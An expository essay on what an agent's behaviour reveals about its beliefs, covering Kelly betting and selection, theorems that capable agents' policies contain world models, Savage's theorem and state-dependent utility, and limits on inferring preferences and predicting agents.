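Kelly's gambler has a wire that is right 70% of the time. The mutual information is 0.082 nats, which equals the growth rate he gets by staking 70% on the team it names. Any stake between 50% and about 86% does better than ignoring the wire, and anything higher loses money in the long run. So a cue creates selection for updating, but an agent that trusts the cue too much would do better to ignore it.

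An inherited reflex can produce the right response to each signal, but Kemp and Bettencourt's agents revise their stakes as they observe which events accompany which signals. The gap between an agent's stakes and the correct ones shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time. If all agents learn about the same environment in the same way, their growth rates converge, which leaves smaller differences for selection to act on.

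This kind of learning is worthwhile only when inherited stakes would be wrong. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* similarly argues that animals' genes can carry information about stable features of the environment, but animals have to learn about faster changes from experience. Meta-training, in which developers train a neural network on many tasks with different probabilities, can create a similar pressure to learn.

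### When every member has its own sensor

So far, all members have received the same signal. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) identifies this as one of two conditions under which the best strategy amounts to a Bayesian computation. The other is that only perfectly adapted members survive. If members also have no memory, the value of a cue is the mutual information.

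Suppose instead that each organism has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time independently of the others. The environment's two states are equally likely. Organisms that match the current state leave two offspring, and the rest die. If every organism always follows its sensor, 70% of them match in every generation. The population then multiplies by 1.4 each generation, a growth rate of 0.336 nats, which is about four times the mutual information between one sensor and the environment. If each organism follows its sensor only 70% of the time, 58% match and the growth rate is 0.148 nats.

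Selection here favours organisms that act as if they were certain of a signal that is wrong 30% of the time. Rivoire and Leibler conclude that a population can in effect have more accurate information than any of its members. Counting the sensor readings across a large population would reveal the state almost for certain, although no organism counts them.

With a shared signal, trusting it completely would wipe out the lineage the first time it was wrong.

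### Okasha's assessment

The difference between shared and separate risks is also central to Okasha's evaluation of the evolutionary argument for Bayesian updating. He first generalises the example of the animal that may meet a snake or a leopard. A policy specifies an action for each signal, and its expected payoff is a sum with one term per signal. The sum is highest only when the action it specifies for each signal has the highest expected payoff given that signal, which is the action a Bayesian with correct probabilities would choose.

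Earlier arguments by Brown and Maher assumed an agent that chooses by expected utility, and showed that such an agent should update by Bayes' rule. Okasha doesn't assume that the organism has beliefs or utilities. His result is stronger in one way, because it shows that no other combination of an updating rule and a choice rule can do better. But a reflex may do equally well, and Okasha thinks many simple animals rely on reflexes.

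The argument also measures evolutionary success by expected number of offspring. This is correct for a large population whose members face independent risks, such as meeting a snake. But when they share a risk, such as a harsh winter, selection also penalises variation in the number of offspring. It can then favour animals that act on biased probabilities, giving too much weight to states in which the whole population does badly.

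Grafen and Curry offer one repair, which is to count an animal's share of the population's total offspring instead of how many offspring it has. Maximising the expected share is the right criterion even when risks are shared. But an animal would have to know how well the others were going to do, and Okasha thinks it probably couldn't. He concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve but that "the case is not watertight". He adds that a weaker case may fit the evidence better, since people are notoriously bad at conditional probabilities.

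### Payoffs can hide beliefs

In the two-task example from Bettencourt and colleagues, a lineage's division of labour differs from its implicit belief because a mismatched member still leaves 1/2 an offspring on average, compared with 2 for a matched one. If the first state has probability p and a fraction x of the lineage is on the first task, the growth rate is

p ln(2x + ½(1 − x)) + (1 − p) ln(½x + 2(1 − x)).

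Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best mixture, x = (p − 0.2)/0.6, a special case of a formula that Bergstrom and Lachmann derive. The best x is five-sixths, the 83% mentioned earlier, when p is 0.7, and 100% when p is 0.8. Since x cannot exceed 100%, the best lineage looks the same whether the first state comes up 80%, 90% or 99% of the time.

The payoffs determine how much is hidden. If mismatched members left 90% as many offspring as matched ones, the best lineage would use both tasks only when p was between about 47% and 53%. Bergstrom and Lachmann also consider three environments and three forms, each of which does twice as well in its own environment as in the others. If two of the environments each occur in 40% of years and the third in 20%, the best lineage never produces the third form, so an observer would find no sign of adaptation to the third environment.

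### Does the population mirror its environment?

Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the mix of tasks comes to mirror the environment, but this depends on members switching tasks when the state changes. If each member keeps to one task, the mix carries over from one state to the next. The ratio of first-task to second-task members is multiplied by four each time the first state occurs and divided by four each time the second does. If the population starts evenly divided and the first state occurs 7 times in 10, the ratio after those ten rounds is 4⁷/4³, or 256 to 1. If the first state keeps occurring at that rate, selection moves the share of members on the first task towards 100%, not 70%.

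The result depends on what the members can do. The table compares the possibilities when the first state comes up 70% of the time.

| Behaviour of members | Share on the first task | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| All keep to the first task | 100% | 0.277 |
| Each picks at random, mirroring the environment | 70% | 0.291 |
| Each picks at random, in the best proportions | 83% | 0.305 |
| All switch to match the state, using a perfect cue | 100% or 0%, averaging 70% | 0.693 |

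Choosing tasks at random in the environment's proportions does better than keeping to one task, but selection does not favour it. The population matches the environment's proportions only in the last row, and only on average over time. In that row each member responds to a cue, so at any moment they are all doing the same task.

The third row also illustrates the biased probabilities in Okasha's argument. A member can expect 1.55 offspring on the first task and 0.95 on the second, but the best lineage sends a sixth of its members to the second. Its members act as if the two states were equally likely, which would make both tasks average 1.25 offspring.

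### Belief in the "as if" sense

The growth law still holds in this example, because it concerns a type's implicit probabilities, not its division of labour. Bettencourt and colleagues calculate these probabilities by dividing each payoff by 2.5. A member on the first task implicitly gives the first state a probability of 2/2.5, or 80%, and a member on the second gives it 20%. A lineage with a fraction x of its members on the first task gives it 0.2 + 0.6x. The fastest-growing lineage has five-sixths of its members on the first task, so its implicit probability is exactly 70%, which is correct. No mixture has an implicit probability above 80%, so if the true probability were 90%, selection would favour the mixture that comes closest.

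Defenders can reply that the growth law implies belief only in this "as if" sense, which is enough to predict which lineage will outgrow which and has precedents. Okasha notes that biologists who say an animal "knows" that a third of food patches are good mean only that it behaves as if it knew. Savage and many other Bayesian decision theorists likewise define a person's probabilities by their choices. But an organism that follows an inherited rule may behave differently from one with an internal model of the world when payoffs change. Suppose mismatches become fatal while the first state still comes up 70% of the time. The best share on the first task then falls from 83% to 70%. An organism that had an internal estimate of 70% and could work out what to do with it could adjust as soon as it noticed the change. A lineage with an inherited 83% would keep to it until selection shifted the mixture.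 In the meantime, its implicit belief would have jumped from 70% to 83%, although nothing inside its members had changed and the environment was no more predictable than before.

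## The case that a capable agent's policy contains a world model

A lineage with an inherited 83% does one thing well, and someone watching it would learn little about its environment. Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue many different goals on request, and argue that a competent agent's choices reveal far more about how its environment works.

AI researchers have long disputed whether intelligent behaviour requires a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them, because the world is its own best model. Engineers have since trained many *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without a component for predicting what will happen. If Richens and colleagues are right, a model-free agent that becomes capable enough has learned a world model anyway.

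### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator responds to the state of some system, and a good one keeps the outcome as predictable as possible. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system.

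But the rule can give the same response in every state. Someone who wants a lamp to stay off can keep pressing its off button without checking whether it is on. The outcome is perfectly predictable, even though the rule "always press" contains no information about the lamp.

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator now gets some data about the system, stores what it needs in memory, and only afterwards learns which of many games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, any two sets of data that imply different probabilities for the system's state will require different moves in at least one game. An optimal regulator's memory must therefore distinguish between them, and in that sense it contains the Bayesian posterior. This result is about which state the system is in, and does not show that the regulator must know how the system would respond to its actions.

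Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The 2025 theorem varies the agent's goals instead of its environment, and the agent can succeed with less knowledge. For example, air pressure and a barometer's reading change together. An agent could learn how likely each combination is after each of its actions without learning that the pressure causes the reading. It would need to know about this causal link only if someone jammed the needle.

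### What the agent must be able to do

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. An environment where the agent can break a vase but never mend it violates this last condition.

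They write the agent's goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens now, next or eventually. A goal can be a chain of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its *depth* is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it must choose the option that is more likely to work.

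For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not randomise. It assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, or about whether its preferences are coherent. The observer must know which goal the agent is pursuing and be able to give it new ones.

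### How choices give a probability

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and closes again each time. An observer who wants to find this number without touching the door can give a robot a goal that can be met in either of two ways. The robot can first turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or it can first turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

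The robot cannot influence whether the door opens, and it can always come back for another push because there is no deadline. Its chance of success therefore depends only on k, the 70%, and which way it turns first.

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

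The better move switches from right to left at k = 7. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the mean, so the observer can divide 7 by the ten pushes to get an estimate of 0.7. If the robot is perfect, the error is at most one divided by the number of pushes. The observer can find the switching point in four questions by using a binary search over k.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may make the worse choice whenever that choice is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 6, turning left has a 35% chance of success and turning right has a 65% chance, so the robot may already turn left. At k = 7 it may still turn right. At k = 5 and k = 8 the worse choice is less than half as likely to succeed, so the robot must make the better one. It must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate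 will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

The observer can do the same for every combination of state, action and next state to fill in the whole table of transition probabilities. With this table and enough computing power, someone could plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest using the method on AI systems that understand their environment better than their supervisors do, so that the supervisors can check a system's plans against a model extracted from that system.

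### How accurate the recovered model is

The theorem bounds the difference between the estimate P̂ and the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P = 0.7 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.22 at n = 10 and 0.09 at n = 50, where n is the depth of the goals. Each push uses two steps of a goal, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first turn uses another step. Depth 10 therefore leaves room for only four pushes, and depth 50 for 24. The bound is pessimistic for a perfect agent, whose error with 24 pushes is at most 1/24, or about 0.04.

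A long enough goal can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) gives a bound of 0.09 if it maintains that performance on goals up to a depth of 491. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned an accurate model, provided that it fails no more often than δ allows.

Rare events are an exception. If the door opens on fewer than about 1.4% of pushes, it is more likely than not to stay shut for all 50 pushes. A perfect robot will then always bet on "at most k", even at k = 0, and the observer will estimate the probability as zero. The robot could pass every test of this length without distinguishing a true figure of 1% from one in a million. So an agent can be highly capable by this standard and still have almost no information about how likely rare disasters are.

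### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each amount of data, they trained ten agents, each on a different sample.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theoretical bound infinite, but the method still worked. With questions of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. If n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 4%, the error shrank in proportion to n^(−1/2), as in the theorem.

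Longer questions helped much less when the agent was poorly trained. For agents trained for 500 steps, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. These agents had probably learned the wrong probabilities, and longer questions can only recover those wrong probabilities more precisely.

The agents were all model-based. Each estimated transition probabilities from its data and used them to plan, and the method had access only to the resulting choices. This is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. The experiment does not test the more controversial claim that a model-free agent would acquire a model by becoming capable.

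### Why a single stake can be enough

A *myopic* agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. For example, a myopic robot that wants to get through one of two doors will choose the one more likely to open. An observer can't tell from that choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The two chances could even be equal, because then either choice would be optimal.

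Yet an observer who knows that Ann follows Kelly's rule can work out her 80% from a single Saturday's stakes. Her stakes reveal more than the robot's choice of one door because she can divide her money in any proportion, and she does best in the long run by dividing it in line with her probabilities. Statisticians call a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities in this way a *proper scoring rule*.

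Nayebi shows how much an observer can learn from yes-or-no choices alone. Suppose someone tosses a hidden coin once, and a light then turns red or green and stays that colour forever. In one world the chance of red is 60%, and in another it is 90%. If the agent can only bet for or against an event, it should always choose the side that includes red, so an optimal agent behaves identically in both worlds. Longer goals help with the robot, which can push the door repeatedly and turn a probability into a count, but they don't help here because the coin is tossed only once.

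The observer can solve this by letting the agent choose between winning if the light is red and winning a lottery with a known chance. The observer repeats the choice with lottery chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If the chance of red is 70%, an optimal agent chooses the light in the seven cases up to 65% and the lottery in the other three. The observer estimates the chance of red as the fraction of cases in which the agent chose the light, which here is 0.7.

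With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of such estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this bound to 0.15. With a single lottery at 50%, which is a fair bet, even a perfect agent's answers could be off by 0.5.

An agent answers all these questions at once when it chooses a stake like Ann's. Suppose it names a number q, and must take the light over every lottery with a chance below q and take the lottery otherwise. If the light's true chance is p, the agent's probability of winning, averaged over all lotteries, is (q − p)²/2 below the best possible, so its best answer is q = p. Under Kelly betting, the corresponding loss is the relative entropy.

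### Agents that fail at some goals, randomise or cannot see

The original theorem requires competence at every goal, which none of the agents in the experiment had. Nayebi's version requires only low regret on average over the test goals, and it allows the agent to randomise.

A bound on average regret is enough to recover an approximate model because a wrong choice reduces the agent's success a lot when the options are far apart and little when they are close. If one branch of a goal has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, picking the worse branch makes the agent's chance of success 89% lower than it could have been. An average regret of 5% on such goals therefore means that the agent chooses wrongly at most 5.6% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, a wrong choice lowers the chance of success by only 4%, so low regret hardly restricts what the agent does. But the options are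 this close only near the switching point, where mistakes have little effect on the estimate. With only an average guarantee, though, the recovered model may be badly wrong about a few transitions.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, prove a narrower claim, that a competent agent's policy contains a partial world model covering only the actions the agent can use reliably, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The agent may also fail at some tasks, as long as the failures are independent. That is a strong assumption, since a robot that misjudges a door in one task will probably misjudge it in the next. The experiments do not test the theorem, because the researchers used a language model directly to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions, without extracting anything from a policy.

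*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the requirement of competence at every goal but lets the agent randomise. The observer now looks for the point at which the robot becomes more likely to turn left than right. The failure rate has to be below one half because the chances of the two branches add up to 100%. A robot that always tosses a coin therefore succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, and the observer learns nothing about the door from its behaviour. The guarantee is also weaker. For ten pushes with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is about 0.37, compared with 0.16 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

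Cifuentes also uses simpler goals. The goal with ten pushes, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible sequences of results. He replaces it with a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, which Richens and colleagues had also used in their experiment. If the door opens 70% of the time, ten openings in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures in a row 9%, and three failures in a row 2.7%. A perfect robot therefore chooses two failures over ten openings, and ten openings over three failures. An observer can work out from these two choices that the door's probability of opening is between 69.8% and 75.5%. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n for goals of this kind, even though the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

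His most surprising result is that the theorem holds even if the agent can't see the state of its environment, or anything at all. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times. Its only real decision is which way to turn at the start, and to get that right it must act as if it knew how often the door opens.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on how he extends the framework. His goals refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. And if goals had to be achieved quickly, wandering at random would no longer be optimal, and the result might fail.

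### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi avoids the first of these problems by using goals about future observations, and this leads to a result about memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. The door at the end opens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other, and the robot's only clue to which corridor it is in is the route it took. If its memory is the same in both corridors, it will make the same bet in both on whether the door will open, and its regret will average at least 44% across the two. An agent whose average regret over many such pairs of corridors is 5% can therefore fail to distinguish the corridors in at most about 11% of the pairs.

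The same reasoning applies to hidden conditions that affect many tasks, such as whether a caretaker has locked up for the weekend. If the right bet depends on the condition, a competent agent must track it. Nayebi compares such variables to moods, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

The classical theorems of control theory left open whether an agent that can't see everything needs a belief state. This result partly answers that question. The agent needs a memory that distinguishes any two histories after which it should make opposite, confident bets. In the corridors, one bit recording whether the robot came from the left or the right would be enough. Such a memory need not contain probabilities, and the agent need not update it by Bayes' rule. If the agent also has to do well on the lotteries, it must draw finer distinctions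 and act as if it held roughly correct probabilities. Even then, the theorem does not show how the agent arrives at them.

### How much the goals demand

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) accept the theorem of Richens and colleagues but object that its class of goals "feels unnatural". Few people would ask a robot to make sure a door opens more than seven times in ten. Harwood and his co-authors instead consider an agent that maximises a single reward, as is standard in reinforcement learning, and ask how much an observer learns about the environment from its policy.

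Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that, with n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log m bits of information for any reward that makes some states worth more than others. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment, that is about 46 bits. A list of 20 choices among 5 actions can't carry more information than that, so in a sense the whole policy is about the environment. But a full world model would consist of 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits is far too little to specify them.

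The objection is a good one, because the only decision that matters in the proof's goals is which of two probabilities is larger. An agent that always gets this right has in effect answered a series of direct questions about its environment. It would be more surprising if competence at everyday tasks were enough to imply a world model. Richens and colleagues anticipate the objection, replying that many real tasks do involve either-or choices, like the maintenance robot's, and that other sets of goals probably suffice too. However, such tasks test only the probabilities that affect the choice. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

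An agent with fixed habits may need a much simpler model than one that has to be ready for anything. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden coin that the agent can either toss again or leave as it is, getting an unreliable reading of it each time. An agent that might leave the coin alone for any length of time could end up with any of infinitely many degrees of confidence that it shows heads, while an agent that never leaves it alone more than twice in a row needs only finitely many. A model that perfectly predicts the second agent's experience could be useless for predicting what would happen if the agent changed its habits. The goals in the theorem rule this out by making the agent try every action in every state.

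Even a complete table of transition probabilities does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi uses a case like the following to show that the recovered model covers the effects of actions but not these counterfactuals. A machine has two buttons, each of which turns on a light half the time. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the light comes on, whichever button someone presses. In the other, the toss decides which of the two buttons works. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions. But if someone presses the first button and the light comes on, the second button would also have worked in the first version and would have failed in the second.

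### The door's probability or the robot's belief

Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's own picture of it. Savage's theorem, by contrast, concerns the beliefs implied by a person's preferences. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with the model its policy contains. An agent may also know more than its choices show, for example if it understands its environment well but plans badly.

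The method can recover the agent's own model if the observer changes one assumption. The observer assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best possible according to its own model, rather than that the agent succeeds nearly as often as possible in the real environment. The mathematics stays the same. But the new assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the method can't then be used to show that the agent has one.

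Suppose the robot plans perfectly but believes that the door opens on half of all pushes. It will switch from right to left at k = 5, and the method will return 0.5. An observer who assumes that the robot is competent will wrongly conclude that the door opens half the time, while one who assumes that it acts on its own model will correctly conclude that it believes this. The robot's record would be enough to reject the assumption of competence, since at k = 5 it succeeds 15% of the time when it could have succeeded 85%. But the record would not establish that the robot acts on a model, because a robot with no beliefs about the door could have made the same choices.

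## The case that behaviour leaves beliefs undetermined

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the observer sets the robot's goals and so knows them. Most observers have to infer both an agent's aims and its beliefs from the same behaviour. Decision theorists have known for decades that two agents with different beliefs can make the same choices if their aims differ in a way that compensates.

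### Savage's theorem

The usual starting point is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered choices between *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world, such as "$100 if it rains and nothing if it is dry". If someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, they rank acts as if by the sum

Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of state s, f(s) is what act f yields in that state, and u is the utility of that outcome. According to the theorem, only one set of probabilities fits the choices. The utilities are also unique, apart from their zero point and unit, which are arbitrary in the same way as those of a temperature scale. If someone is indifferent between $100 if it rains and a 70% chance of $100 in a lottery, for example, their probability of rain is 70%.

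Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this doesn't settle what the person believes. The sum uses the same utility function in every state, so it assumes that $100 is worth as much on a wet day as on a dry one. Without that assumption, an observer can replace the probabilities p with any nonzero probabilities q and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Each term of the sum stays the same, so the new probabilities and utilities rank every act as the old ones did.

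Savage's axioms imply that someone who prefers $10 to $5 on wet days also prefers it on dry days, but not that the extra $5 matters equally on both. The economist Edi Karni calls the assumption that it matters equally a "convention", because it has no consequences for choice.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with exchange rates. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it is dry. A woman making small bets is indifferent between $100 if it rains and $100 if it is dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks rain is 50% likely. But she must also be indifferent between £100 if it rains and £50 if it is dry. If a pound is instead worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks rain is only one-third likely. We can't tell from her bets which currency has a constant value to her.

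### One set of stakes, many beliefs

The same problem arises in the betting pool. Suppose a bettor divides all her money between rain and dry weather so as to maximise

p₁v₁ ln b₁ + p₂v₂ ln b₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are her probabilities of rain and dry weather, b₁ and b₂ are the fractions she stakes on them, and v₁ and v₂ measure how much money matters to her in each case. At the best division, moving a cent from one stake to the other gains her nothing, so p₁v₁/b₁ equals p₂v₂/b₂. Her stakes are therefore proportional to probability times value.

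If a bettor stakes 70% on rain and 30% on dry weather, she may think rain is 70% likely and value money equally in both cases. Or she may think rain is 50% likely and value money in wet and dry weather in the ratio 7 to 3, perhaps because she enjoys spending it more on wet weekends. The same stakes also fit a belief that rain is 90% likely, if that ratio is 7 to 27.

Offering her different odds doesn't separate her probabilities from her values, because a Kelly bettor's stakes don't depend on the odds. More complicated bets don't help, since her probabilities and values always appear multiplied together. Watching her respond to evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet Saturday as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, a belief of 70% rises to 82% and a belief of 50% rises to 67%. She stakes 82% on rain in both cases, given the values that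 go with each belief. An observer could therefore be certain that she updates by Bayes' rule and still not know any of her probabilities.

Selection cannot separate the explanations either. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a bettor's money grows fastest when she stakes 70% on rain and 30% on dry weather, whatever her reason for doing so. Selection therefore favours accurate beliefs among bettors who value money equally in all weather, but among those who value money in rain and in dry weather in the ratio 7 to 3, it favours those who wrongly think rain is 50% likely. An accurate bettor with these values would stake about 84% on rain, and her money would grow more slowly. So the growth law supports the claim that selection favours accurate *implicit* beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence about what the winners actually think.

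### Separating beliefs from values

An observer could separate the bettor's belief from her values by asking what she would stake if the chance of rain were 50%. She will answer 50% if she values money equally in rain and dry weather, and 70% if she values it in the ratio 7 to 3. Knowing her values, the observer can then infer her belief from her actual stakes. But nobody can set the chance of rain to 50%, so the observer has to rely on what she says she would do.

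Economists have proposed other ways to pick out one set of probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, allow values to depend on events and accept that many probabilities then fit the same choices. They select one on economic grounds. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) compares two systems of axioms from the early 1980s. One requires the observer to choose an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so its answer isn't unique. The other gives a unique answer, but this may differ from the one a classic theorem gives when the agent's preferences are the same in every state. So even if a system gives a unique answer, that answer isn't guaranteed to be the agent's belief.

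Another approach uses only the agent's choices, but it works only if the agent can influence the states. Suppose a shopkeeper can bet on whether there will be a burglary tonight, and locking her shop costs her nothing. She thinks the chance of a burglary is 50% if she leaves the shop open and 20% if she locks it, so she leaves it open when she bets on a burglary and locks it when she bets against one.

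Her bets can't be explained by supposing that she thinks the chance of a burglary is 70% with the shop open and cares less about money after a burglary. Her bets with the shop open would then require money to have a weight of 5/7 after a burglary and 5/3 otherwise. With the same weights, her bets with the shop locked would require probabilities of 0.28 for a burglary and 0.48 for no burglary, which add up to only 0.76. Every other rival explanation also requires probabilities that don't add up to 1.

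Baccelli, who credits the main insight to Jacques Drèze, proves that this works whenever the agent can bring about enough different sets of probabilities, meaning at least as many linearly independent sets as there are states. The proof assumes that the value of money depends on the state but not also on the act, so it would need extending if, for instance, locking up is a nuisance.

Baccelli shows that choices can reveal the beliefs of some agents who don't maximise expected utility, even when those agents have no influence over the states. Many economists had thought such influence was necessary. One kind of agent considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that makes it look worst. Different acts look worst under different sets, which helps the observer in the same way as in the shopkeeper example. But the probabilities recovered this way may reflect the agent's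 caution as well as its beliefs. Choices alone still don't determine the beliefs of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no influence over the states.

### When the agent may also be irrational

All this assumes that the agent pursues its aims rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They explain a policy by a *reward function*, which is what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns what it wants into what it does. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. They suppose that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

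Any reward function then fits the behaviour, because the planner might ignore it. Ann always puts 80% of her money on rain. Perhaps she wants nothing and bets out of habit, or perhaps she wants only to place this exact bet. She might also want above all to avoid this bet, but always do what she wants least. The ordinary explanation is that she wants money and is good at getting it, but her bets also fit the reverse explanation, that she wants to lose money and is extremely bad at losing it.

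The same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four of a kind would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants the money, she has probably judged from the cards that she will win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has probably judged from his confidence that she will lose. Examining her decision procedure could show which explanation is right, but only if the observer can tell what each part represents.

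### Whether simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists routinely do, doesn't rule out the stranger explanations of Ann's bets. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function generates the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The strange explanations are barely longer than that program, since they consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. Reversing an explanation takes only a couple of minus signs. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the strange explanations can run almost as fast as the policy.

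They also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to separate this bias from the person's real liking for chocolate, for every person and every product. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements, and individuals change their minds.

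The best reply is that the true explanation may be complicated without being more complicated than the alternatives. Each strange explanation contains a program for the person's whole policy, and the shortest such program may work by representing their real goals and how they pursue them. If so, the true explanation is no more complicated than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complicated, but much of their evidence shows only that human behaviour is hard to explain. Still, nobody has found a simple way to get from a person's behaviour to a list of their mistakes, and the shortest program for a human brain's behaviour may not divide into goals and planning.

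Critics can also object that the same argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could instead propose that there are no initial conditions and that the laws list everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics. But either version works for predicting events, just as any of the explanations works for predicting Ann's bets. The choice matters when someone asks what would have happened under other conditions, or what Ann believes.

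A third reply appeals to what people say. Someone who says "I'd exercise if I had more willpower" seems to identify a mistake in their own behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann count speech as part of the policy, and treating it as sincere requires what they call a *normative assumption* about the speaker. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

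I find nothing in these replies that removes the need for such assumptions, but they do weaken the claim that simplicity contributes nothing.

### Beliefs about situations that have not arisen

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, grant the observer much more. Their agent is rational, the observer knows what it is trying to maximise, and the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its familiar environment. Even so, its behaviour there may not reveal what it would do elsewhere.

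In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients recover on A and 60% on B. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a healthy level. The AI might have either of two causal models. Both fit all the existing data, but they imply different choices for the new patients.

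| Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, under both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% | A |

The models can differ this much because only 40% of the familiar patients have healthy blood pressure. With or without the second drug, half of these patients recover on A and all recover on B, which is 20% and 40% of all patients. The data contain nothing about how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure was healthy. The AI may therefore expect anything from 20% to 80% of patients to recover on A, and anything from 40% to 100% on B.

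In the worst case for B, the AI expects 40% of patients to recover on B and 80% on A, so B trails by 40 percentage points. In the worst case for A, it expects 20% to recover on A and 100% on B, so A trails by 80 points. Since either treatment could do worse than the other, the observer can't rule out either choice.

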